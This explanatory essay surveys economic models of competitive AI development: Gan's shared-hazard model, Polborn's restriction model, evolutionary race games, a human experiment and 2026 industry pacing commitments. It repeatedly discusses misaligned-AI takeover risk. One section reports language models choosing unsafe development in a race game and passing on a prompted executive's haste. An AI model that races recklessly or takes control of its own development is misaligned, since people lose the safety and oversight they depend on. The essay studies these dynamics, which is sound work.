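A developer with no rivals could still build a misaligned AI. The 2013 model can't show how much of the danger a contest adds, because any team in it can remove all of its own risk by taking full precautions. In Li Gan's model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, slower progress gives researchers longer to learn how to control AI, but some danger remains at any speed. Gan can then compare the danger when three labs race and when the same labs follow a common speed limit.

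### From computing power to risk

The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and researching safety. In the baseline, labs that race devote 45 percent to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months. Research also speeds up as AI improves, and by the end of the period AI makes researchers ten times as productive as it did at the start.

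At the baseline rate, each month of safety research removes about 8 percent of the remaining danger, so a year of research removes nearly two-thirds of it.

Each gain in capability carries some risk, and so does each month that the labs spend running AI they don't fully understand. Delay therefore has a drawback for safety as well as a benefit. Gan adds all the danger up into a total hazard, H, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−H). A 75 percent risk of catastrophe corresponds to an H of about 1.39. When the labs are racing, an extra month of delay lowers H by about 0.11 through added knowledge and raises it by about 0.03 through longer exposure. The net drop of about 0.08 raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 25 to about 27 percent.

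### Why no lab takes the extra month

A catastrophe ruins all three labs. If they avoid one, each lab keeps its business, and one of them also wins commercial leadership, which is worth three times as much as a single lab's business. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent when all three are level.

If all three labs delay by a month, nobody's chance of winning changes, and the only drawback is that the labs wait longer for their profits. Gan assumes this lowers the value of those profits by 0.25 percent. The labs should therefore keep slowing down together as long as an extra month reduces the hazard by more than 0.25 percentage points (0.0025 on the scale of H).

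A lab that delays alone loses the same 0.25 percent by waiting and another 2.5 percent because its rivals become more likely to win. It also makes only one of the three projects safer. The lab would need its own delay to reduce the industry's hazard by 2.75 points, which means that the same delay by all three would have to reduce it by about 8.3 points. Gan calls this threshold a hurdle and splits it into three parts:

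r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π = 0.25 + 0.5 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent a month.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly loss from waiting, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first part is impatience, which the labs would feel even if they acted together. The second comes from the shared hazard, since each lab ignores the harm its research could do to the other two. The third is the contest for the prize. The total is 33 times the hurdle the labs would use if they acted together.

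### What racing costs the labs

If all the labs followed the rule that is best for them as a group, each would put only 0.06 percent of its computing power into capability research. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 6 percent. The takeoff period would still last only 69 months, because computing power keeps doubling.

Each lab has a one-in-three chance of winning with or without the common rule, so the rule changes its expected payoff only by raising the chance of survival and lengthening the wait. The chance of survival rises from 25 to 94 percent, a factor of about 3.8. Waiting 51 months longer reduces the value of what survives by about 12 percent. Each lab's expected payoff is therefore about 3.3 times as high under the rule as in the race. Even if each month of waiting reduced that value by 1 percent instead of 0.25 percent, the expected payoff would still be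 more than twice as high as in the race.

A government might not tolerate a delay of more than four years, especially if it has foreign rivals. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the best version would reduce the risk to 47 percent and still double each lab's expected payoff. A 12-month limit may be closer to what an American rule could achieve without China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

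### Separating the contest from the shared hazard

Both forces disappear under a common rule. To find out how much each contributes, Gan removes them one at a time.

| Conditions | Computing power for capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| A head start no longer helps a lab win | 0.33% | 12% |
| The labs compete, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
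| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

When Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls by 63 percentage points, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the shared-hazard problem lowers the risk by only 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger is three times as responsive to any reason to hurry, including the prize.

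The average over the two orders is 65 percent. On that basis, the contest accounts for about 45 of the 75 percentage points of risk and the shared-hazard problem for about 24. The other 6 remain under the common rule. An agreement to share the prize could therefore remove much of the danger, but labs with nothing to win from each other would still go faster than is best for them as a group.

### How far to trust the numbers

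Gan took the main inputs from AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. These inputs are a takeoff period of 1.5 years, three leading companies, a 75 percent chance of AI takeover at full speed, and a chance of about 40 percent if independent assessors held each company to a limit on risk. Gan also assumes that the 40 percent chance would result from a 12-month pause.

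The contest matters less at a lower level of danger. Gan also tries a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the chance the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The common rule then lowers the risk to about 4 percent and multiplies each lab's expected payoff by only about 1.2. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first, 20 percent if he removes it second, and 44 percent on average. The average equals about 9 percentage points of risk, compared with 45 in the baseline.

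The result is also partly circular. Gan has no direct measurement of how much a head start is worth. The model assumes that labs know the risk is 75 percent and still put half their computing power into capability research, and Gan makes the contest strong enough to explain that choice. But real labs may invest so heavily because they think the danger is small. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, impatience and the shared-hazard problem are enough in the model to make labs put more than half their computing power into capability research, even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they may understate the risk in Gan's scenario, but they make it hard to infer a strong contest from heavy investment in capability research.

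The calibration also fails if takeoff takes less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes 50 percent research a stable choice. Each month with dangerous AI carries so much risk that a lab whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better by going as fast as possible or by almost stopping. This is a serious limitation, because the median forecasts of takeoff length that Gan cites range from 9 to 18 months. If Gan keeps the baseline strength of the contest but no longer requires labs to choose 50 percent, the labs put 95 percent into research when takeoff takes 9 or 12 months. The risk is then 77 to 79 percent, and the contest's share of the gap hardly changes.

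The model fails in a third case, when safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes. If the risk would still be above about 49 percent after a 12-month pause, the model again can't reproduce labs that choose 50 percent research.

A precise risk estimate may not mean much, as the Manhattan Project's calculations about igniting the atmosphere show. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Polborn calls the idea of such an exact bound "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. Gan's percentages have the same weakness, so they are most useful for showing how the forces interact. The finding that racing hurts the labs themselves is more robust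 than any estimate of the size of that harm.

### Restraint, openness and audits

One careful lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would bring. The model's payoffs imply that the careful lab ends up about a fifth worse off than in the race, while each rival's expected payoff roughly doubles.

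If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals might even speed up. In the model, they slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times as valuable as the business each lab keeps anyway, where N is the number of labs. With two labs this is always true. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times as much, and with four, more than eight times. A lab considering slowing down alone can therefore expect a better response from one rival than from several.

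Publishing capability findings would remove the reason to race if every lab published everything immediately. No lab could get ahead by doing more research. Each lab's work would move all of them forward, so each would share in the danger and the benefit of faster progress in the same proportion. The labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone ordering them to.

This differs from the openness in the 2013 model, where teams learned how capable their rivals were but could not use those rivals' discoveries. It is also hard to achieve. A lab that published a few months late would have a head start for those months, and private research would bring back part of the contest. Foreign rivals would also receive the findings, which Gan leaves out.

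In the model, audits reduce risk less if labs can still choose their speed. Suppose audits make every lab raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent. The labs respond by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk would be about 4 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, leaves labs free to choose their speed.

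Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25 percent more productive and labs kept their speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs speed up, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. The extra speed cancels about a quarter of the improvement, a mild case of the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues studied.

The first of these results probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up. A lab that puts 25 percent of its computing power into safety and 75 percent into capability has none left to serve customers. The model allows this because it doesn't count revenue during takeoff, but a real company would need that revenue to pay for its computers.

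### Why more firms might mean less safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that competition, which economists usually expect to benefit the public, can harm it when firms must divide scarce resources between speed and safety.

If two firms share a fixed pool of chips, money and researchers, each can devote a good part of its share to safety. If ten firms share the same pool, each puts a larger fraction of its share into trying to outpace the rest, so the industry as a whole puts more into speed and less into safety. In the 2013 model, precautions also fall as the number of teams grows.

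When more than a critical number of firms compete, building AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that succeeds. An invented example shows why firms might still race. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm. With a few firms, the risk of catastrophe might be 20 percent, and building AGI would be worth 80 − 20 = 60. With many, the risk might be 60 percent, and building it would be worth 40 − 60 = −20. But if a rival builds it instead, a firm faces the same risk with no chance of the reward, for an expected value of −60. Each firm would therefore rather build AGI than let a rival do so, even though all of them would prefer that nobody built it.

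An article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda explaining that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The article adds that this could explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. A rule that binds everyone would free them from a competition that none of them can safely quit on their own.

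Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms use some of the resources for safety, but more dangerous when the number of firms exceeds it. Restricting access to chips could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms but increase it when there are few. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest other policies that can help in some circumstances, including mergers, binding commitments to go slower, and a cautious public project.

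According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly promised to move more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan is less optimistic about such commitments. In Gan's model, whether competitors slow down depends on the prize and the number of rivals, and their response is too weak to replace a common rule.

### Why more firms might mean more safety

An earlier model by Polborn alone reaches the opposite conclusion. In it, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger, but if any developer loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The least restricted AI therefore determines the risk for the whole group.

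In equilibrium, every developer chooses the same restrictions. A developer that was stricter than the rest would be less likely to win and would make no one safer, so it would loosen its restrictions to match theirs. It would not become looser than the others, because it alone would then be adding to the risk.

A single developer would accept no risk at all, since it has nobody to beat. The danger appears with a second developer, and two is the worst number. When N developers are level, going slightly further than the others raises a developer's chance of winning in proportion to

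(N − 1)/N².

A developer's gain from being reckless is 0.25 with two developers, 0.22 with three and 0.16 with five. The harm it would suffer in a catastrophe is about the same with four rivals as with one, so developers have less reason to be reckless as the group grows. This result requires that no developer value the prize more than avoiding the catastrophe.

The table compares the two models. In Polborn's, winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, the risk rises steadily as developers loosen their restrictions, and an AI 1 percent stronger than a rival's has about 35 percent better odds of beating it. The figures are for the safest equilibrium.

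| Number of developers | Risk in Gan's model | Risk in Polborn's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 40% |
| 5 | 81% | 38% |

Polborn's own formula gives a larger decline, to 32 percent with five developers, but it accounts only for very small changes in the strength of a developer's AI. At that level of risk, one of the five could still gain by making its AI about 6 percent stronger than the others, so the group would not stay there. With larger changes included, the risk settles at about 38 percent with five developers and 34 percent with ten.

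In this model, the number of developers matters less than how decisive a small advantage is. If a 1 percent advantage improved a developer's odds by only 3 percent instead of 35, the risk with two developers would fall from 42 percent to about 7 percent.

The risk also depends more on the most reckless developer than on the number of developers. If one of five valued the prize three times as much as the others, it would push the whole group's risk to about 62 percent. Adding developers therefore reduces the danger only if the newcomers are no more reckless than those already in the race. With any number of developers, unrestrained development is a second possible equilibrium, because one developer's caution achieves nothing when all the others are unrestrained.

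### Which account fits AI

The models give different results because they combine the developers' risks differently. In Gan's baseline, the industry's hazard is the average of the labs' hazards, so when one lab in a group of five speeds up, the industry's hazard rises by only a fifth of the hazard that lab adds. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes further than the rest raises everyone's risk by the full amount, however large the group is.

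Polborn's assumption would fit AI if all developers used similar methods and faced the same hidden limit. If one system at a given level was safe, others at that level would be too, and ten labs would be no more dangerous than the most reckless of them. But labs train different systems with different safeguards and security, so each new project adds another chance for something to go wrong. Gan tests this possibility by giving each additional lab its own hazard. The pressure to race then peaks at three labs and eases with more, which partly agrees with Polborn, but the total risk still rises with each lab up to five, the largest number tested.

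Competition could also make firms wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may hurry to deploy AI when being first brings an advantage, particularly if their technologies are similar, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Waiting makes sense when firms can survive and study a rival's accidents, but it offers much less protection against a system that takes control the first time it fails.

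More competitors probably make a race for advanced AI more dangerous, but Polborn's model is a good reason not to assume that the danger keeps growing in proportion to their number. In both his model and Gan's, two developers are more dangerous than one. Merging all the projects would remove that added risk but put one organization in charge of the most powerful AI, a danger that neither model includes.

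## What people, language models and AI companies do under competitive pressure

Most race models assume that developers work out what is best for them and expect their rivals to do the same. People may instead panic, copy each other or hold back on principle. Researchers have tested how people and language models behave in simplified races. In 2026 the leading AI companies had to decide, in public, how far to slow down when their rivals might not.

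### Strategies that spread by imitation

The simplified races come from an evolutionary model in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In the model, many teams race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, so no team has to calculate anything. A team can always take precautions, never take them, or start by taking them and then copy its rival's last move.

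Skipping precautions makes a team s times as fast, but a team that never takes precautions has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its own earnings. In a short race, the prize matters far more than what a team earns along the way. The table shows what a team earns per unit of time in such a race when s is 1.5, on a scale where winning the whole prize at the safe pace counts as 1.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
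|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Team is unsafe | 1.5(1 − p) | 0.75(1 − p) |

Two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones if 0.5 > 0.75(1 − p), which is true when the risk p is above one third. In general, the condition is p > 1 − 1/s.

For safety to spread, a safe team must also earn more on average than an unsafe team against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. The safe team averages 0.25 and the unsafe team 1.125(1 − p), so the risk p has to be above 78 percent. In general, p must exceed 1 − 1/(3s). Between 33 and 78 percent, teams drift toward being unsafe even though they would all earn more if they were all safe. In a simulation, the unsafe strategy had a long-run share of 81 percent when the risk was 75 percent, and almost vanished when it was 90 percent.

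Copying the rival's last move does not help in a short race, because a team that plays safe for one round against an unsafe rival falls behind permanently. In a very long race, losing a round matters little, and the unsafe strategy's share falls to 13 to 20 percent when the risk is 75 percent. Han and colleagues infer that publicity about AGI being close could itself make developers less careful.

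### A race game for people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned this kind of model into an online game. Participants played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned a company more points immediately, with 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

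The game lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so games averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

At the end of the game, a winner could lose everything, including the prize. The probability of this was the fraction of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything. A player who came second kept its earnings from the rounds and faced no risk.

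The next table, calculated from these rules, gives a player's average earnings if each side makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

When the maximum risk was 10 percent, a player did better with Unsafe whatever the rival did. At 60 and 90 percent, the choice between always Safe and always Unsafe was a stag hunt, in which each player did best by matching the other. But players could also switch between rounds, and a single Unsafe round was enough to beat a rival who never responded to it. Even at 90 percent, playing one early Unsafe round against such a rival earned about 97 points on average, compared with 59 for staying level. As in the 2013 model, the player with even the smallest lead won the whole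 prize, so players had good reason to watch each other.

Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and neither came true. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how often those people chose Unsafe, but found no such pattern among the 338 participants in the main analysis.

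Participants' failure to respond to danger is a problem for theories in which players weigh risks accurately. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that an evolutionary model of this game, in its standard setting, predicts 98 percent Unsafe choices when the maximum risk is 60 percent and 2 percent when it is 90 percent. Domingos and Han could match their participants' behavior only by making the imitation in the model much noisier.

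After these failures, they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival was associated with a higher chance of choosing Unsafe, for example about 65 percent instead of 50 percent. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

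The effect of falling behind, which gave the study its title, was less certain. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. If position made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 5 percent of the time, or 11 percent when the analysis leaves out players' first choices. This modestly supports the prediction by Stafford and colleagues that those who are behind take more risks.

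Even the stronger pattern does not prove that one player's recklessness caused the other's, because each choice depended on everything the pair had done before. A follow-up study could test for causation by pairing people with a programmed rival whose moves the experimenters control.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more careful people would be without one. One player's recklessness also could not ruin the other, though that is the central danger in a race for advanced AI. The stakes were tiny, and a chief executive who feared a real catastrophe might be much more careful than someone playing for points. But they would also face investors and employees who wanted results.

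If AI developers do respond to each other more than to the level of danger, better evidence of danger may change their behavior less than people who argue for holding back assume. Seeing a rival hold back might change it more.

### Language models in the same race

AI systems now help build their successors, so their conduct in a race may matter too. In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. They collected 60 sequences of play from each model and compared the first five rounds with 340 human sequences.

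| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano and people have nearly the same average but play very differently. At every level of risk, individual people ranged from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe, while most models kept to a narrow range. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, but at least 93 percent of each Claude model's games fell into two.

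The models also differed in what influenced their choices. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is closer to the best strategy given the payoffs than anything people did. Over whole games, Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe 100 percent of the time at the lowest risk and 54 percent at the highest, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12 and 15 percent at every risk level. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and Claude Sonnet 5, but for GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the distance between the two players.

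Instructions had by far the largest effect. In a separate test, the researchers gave each model one of six descriptions of the executive it was playing, ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. Pham and colleagues point out that the two results are hard to compare, because a description in a prompt is an instruction and not a preference the model already had. But the size of the effect on the models suggests that a company in a hurry could easily pass its haste on to its AI agents.

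Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the group grew. These results do little to settle the disagreement between Gan and Polborn over the number of competitors, because the payoffs also changed with group size and each setting had only ten races.

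Cause and effect are also easy to confuse in the group games. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it led and 33 percent when it was last, which could suggest that falling behind made it reckless. With the most risk-loving descriptions, it chose Unsafe more often when it led (63 percent) than when it was last (50 percent), probably because choosing Unsafe moves a player forward, so the most reckless players tend to be in front.

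It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven in the main comparison. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a move changed the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. Five of the seven models are also small, inexpensive versions. The results show that language models race in different ways, but the results are poor evidence of what the most capable systems would do with a real research budget.

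### Company promises that depend on rivals

Some AI companies have written a version of the copying strategy into their safety policies. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception, on the reasoning that if a rival was already creating a serious danger, Anthropic's own addition to it would be small.

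This reasoning holds in Polborn's model, where matching the most reckless developer adds no danger. But if each project brings its own chance of an accident, relaxing safeguards adds danger whatever the rival has done. When several companies have such exceptions, one careless release can give all of them a reason to lower their standards.

Such an exception shows that a company expects competitive pressure, but not that it has given in to it. The best-known evidence that OpenAI gave in is the fall in testing time from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3, which insiders attributed to competition. This fits models of AI races well, since OpenAI had a clear lead when it released GPT-4 and a much smaller one two years later. But by then it also had more testing experience and had built different kinds of AI models, and nobody can observe how long it would have tested o3 without rivals.

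There is also evidence of restraint. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI said in August 2026 it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. He adds that Anthropic had gone back and forth on whether slowing down on its own was worthwhile. In November, Anthropic decided to do so, at least briefly, when it delayed pretraining by six weeks.

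These cases are hard to reconcile with a simple prisoner's dilemma in which a company always races. They fit models in which a company slows down when it thinks the danger is high enough. But a company might also slow down to protect its reputation or avoid legal trouble, and outsiders can rarely tell which motive mattered.

### The call to pace the frontier

During the summer of 2026, the companies began to say openly that they wanted to slow down, but not alone. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

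On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

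Pachocki soon went further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as believing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards.

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, on September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of its publication.

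Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling capable ones. With today's models, he believes, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
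- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, without waiting for anyone else. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. This is a small example of one company copying another's precaution, in contrast to the copied recklessness in the game. But giving evaluators badges and laptops need not slow a company down, so this step was easier to match than a delay would be.

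The call also had critics. According to Berkowitz, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Other critics, cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

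Palihapitiya's suspicion is reasonable, since limiting how fast all companies can develop AI would tend to keep the leading ones ahead. But a company could benefit from a slowdown and still be right that slowing down would reduce the danger.

The companies' endorsements of a slowdown reveal little about what they will do, because both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt give each side a reason to call for everyone to slow down. A company's actions while it is still unsure what its rivals will do are more informative. OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, though delaying a stock listing does not by itself slow research. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators it promised. He also outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from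 fully taking over its own development.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

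The Accord avoids the problem that makes restraint difficult in the race models, because all six companies take on the same duties at the same time and none has to fall behind. It is also much less demanding than the September call. None of its duties limits how fast a company may develop AI, and in Gan's model labs respond to audits partly by speeding up. Keeping these commitments would show that the companies can honor a shared promise when it does little to weaken their position in the race, but a promise to delay a model while a rival was catching up would be harder to keep.

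## Whether restraint can last

Many models of AI races let each faction choose its strategy only once, but real developers can watch each other and change speed. If one breaks a promise to hold back, the others can start racing too, and fear of that response might keep them all slow. Two models from 2026 give opposite results on whether fear of disaster makes rivals hold back.

### Two firms that can slow down together

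*Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes two firms that care only about profit and choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Each firm's profits rise as its own AI improves and fall as its rival's does. Safety research steadily raises the level of AI that is safe, but more slowly than a firm at full speed improves its AI. There is a risk of disaster only while at least one firm's AI is above the safe level, and a disaster ends both firms' profits forever.

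The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace, advancing only as fast as safety research does. If the annual risk is the same at every level above the safe one, two cutoffs determine what they do:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, α is how much a year of full-speed development adds to a firm's own profits, and β is how much it reduces its rival's profits. If α is 30 percent, β is 20 percent and g is one half, the cutoffs are 5 and 15 percent.

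| Annual risk of disaster above the safe level | What the firms can keep doing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 15% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15% | Only pacing |

Profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both pace themselves. When the annual risk is below 5 percent, the firms value the extra growth more than safety, so neither wants to slow down.

Between 5 and 15 percent, both firms would rather pace, but only if each expects the other to. In one example from the paper, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced. If the rival would slow down after catching up, the leader does better by waiting. The firms can also enforce pacing by agreeing to race forever if either breaks the deal.

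Above 15 percent, endless racing is no longer stable, because a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down even if it expects its rival to keep racing. It gives up 15 points of growth but avoids a larger risk until the rival catches up.

These results depend on how far AI is already beyond the safe level, because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause. If two evenly matched firms discount future profits by 15 percent a year and the annual risk is 10 percent, they will pause only if safety research can catch up within about three years. At a 20 percent risk, the limit is about five years. If catching up would take longer, both race, even though the risk is above the upper cutoff. Restraint is therefore easier to begin before AI gets far ahead of safety research.

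Faster safety research also helps. If it moved at 80 percent of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 6 percent, because the firms would give up less growth by keeping to its pace. By contrast, Stafford and colleagues found that a small safety advance could lead rivals to deploy a dangerous technology, an effect known as risk compensation.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies often have more advanced systems internally than the ones they have released. A firm that promised to pace could therefore race in secret and build a lead before its rival noticed. When the risk is between the two cutoffs, pacing lasts only if rivals learn of new progress soon enough. Secrecy does the most harm when the risk is only just high enough to make restraint worthwhile. In the example above, rivals must learn of new progress within about one year if the annual risk is 6 percent, and within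 almost six years if it is 10 percent.

Those delays are probably too generous, because the model treats unreleased AI as harmless and assumes that a secret lead brings only higher profits, not control over the rival. The model still supports Amodei's proposal to embed outside evaluators in AI companies, since they could report internal progress before a release.

Faster detection does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can never restart once they stop. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop once the risk is high enough. If detection is slow, a firm that stops may fall far behind before its rival follows, so both may race until there is a disaster. Somewhat faster detection can make each firm prefer to stop second, because it loses little by waiting to learn whether its rival has stopped. If both wait, neither stops.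 Detection must be faster still before a firm can safely stop first.

Each firm may also worry that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that with little trust, firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. With high trust, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

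Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two countries that are each ready to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost, I. With probability π, its AI works as intended and brings it a prize, V, while the other country gets nothing. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each country D. Their expected payoffs are:

first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

other country: −(1 − π)D

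The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. A country would rather be first whenever V is greater than I/π, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose π is 80 percent, V is 30, I is 10 and D is 100. The country that deploys first can expect to lose 6 points, and the other can expect to lose 20. Each would therefore rather deploy first than let its rival do so. If D rises to 1,000, the expected losses rise to 186 and 200, but the difference is still 14 points.

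When D, the harm from a disaster, is 100, a country racing its rival deploys if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but it can expect to gain only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". When D is 1,000, the region extends from 12.5 to 262.5. A worse disaster does not change the prize value at which countries start to deploy, but it widens the range in which they deploy at an expected loss.

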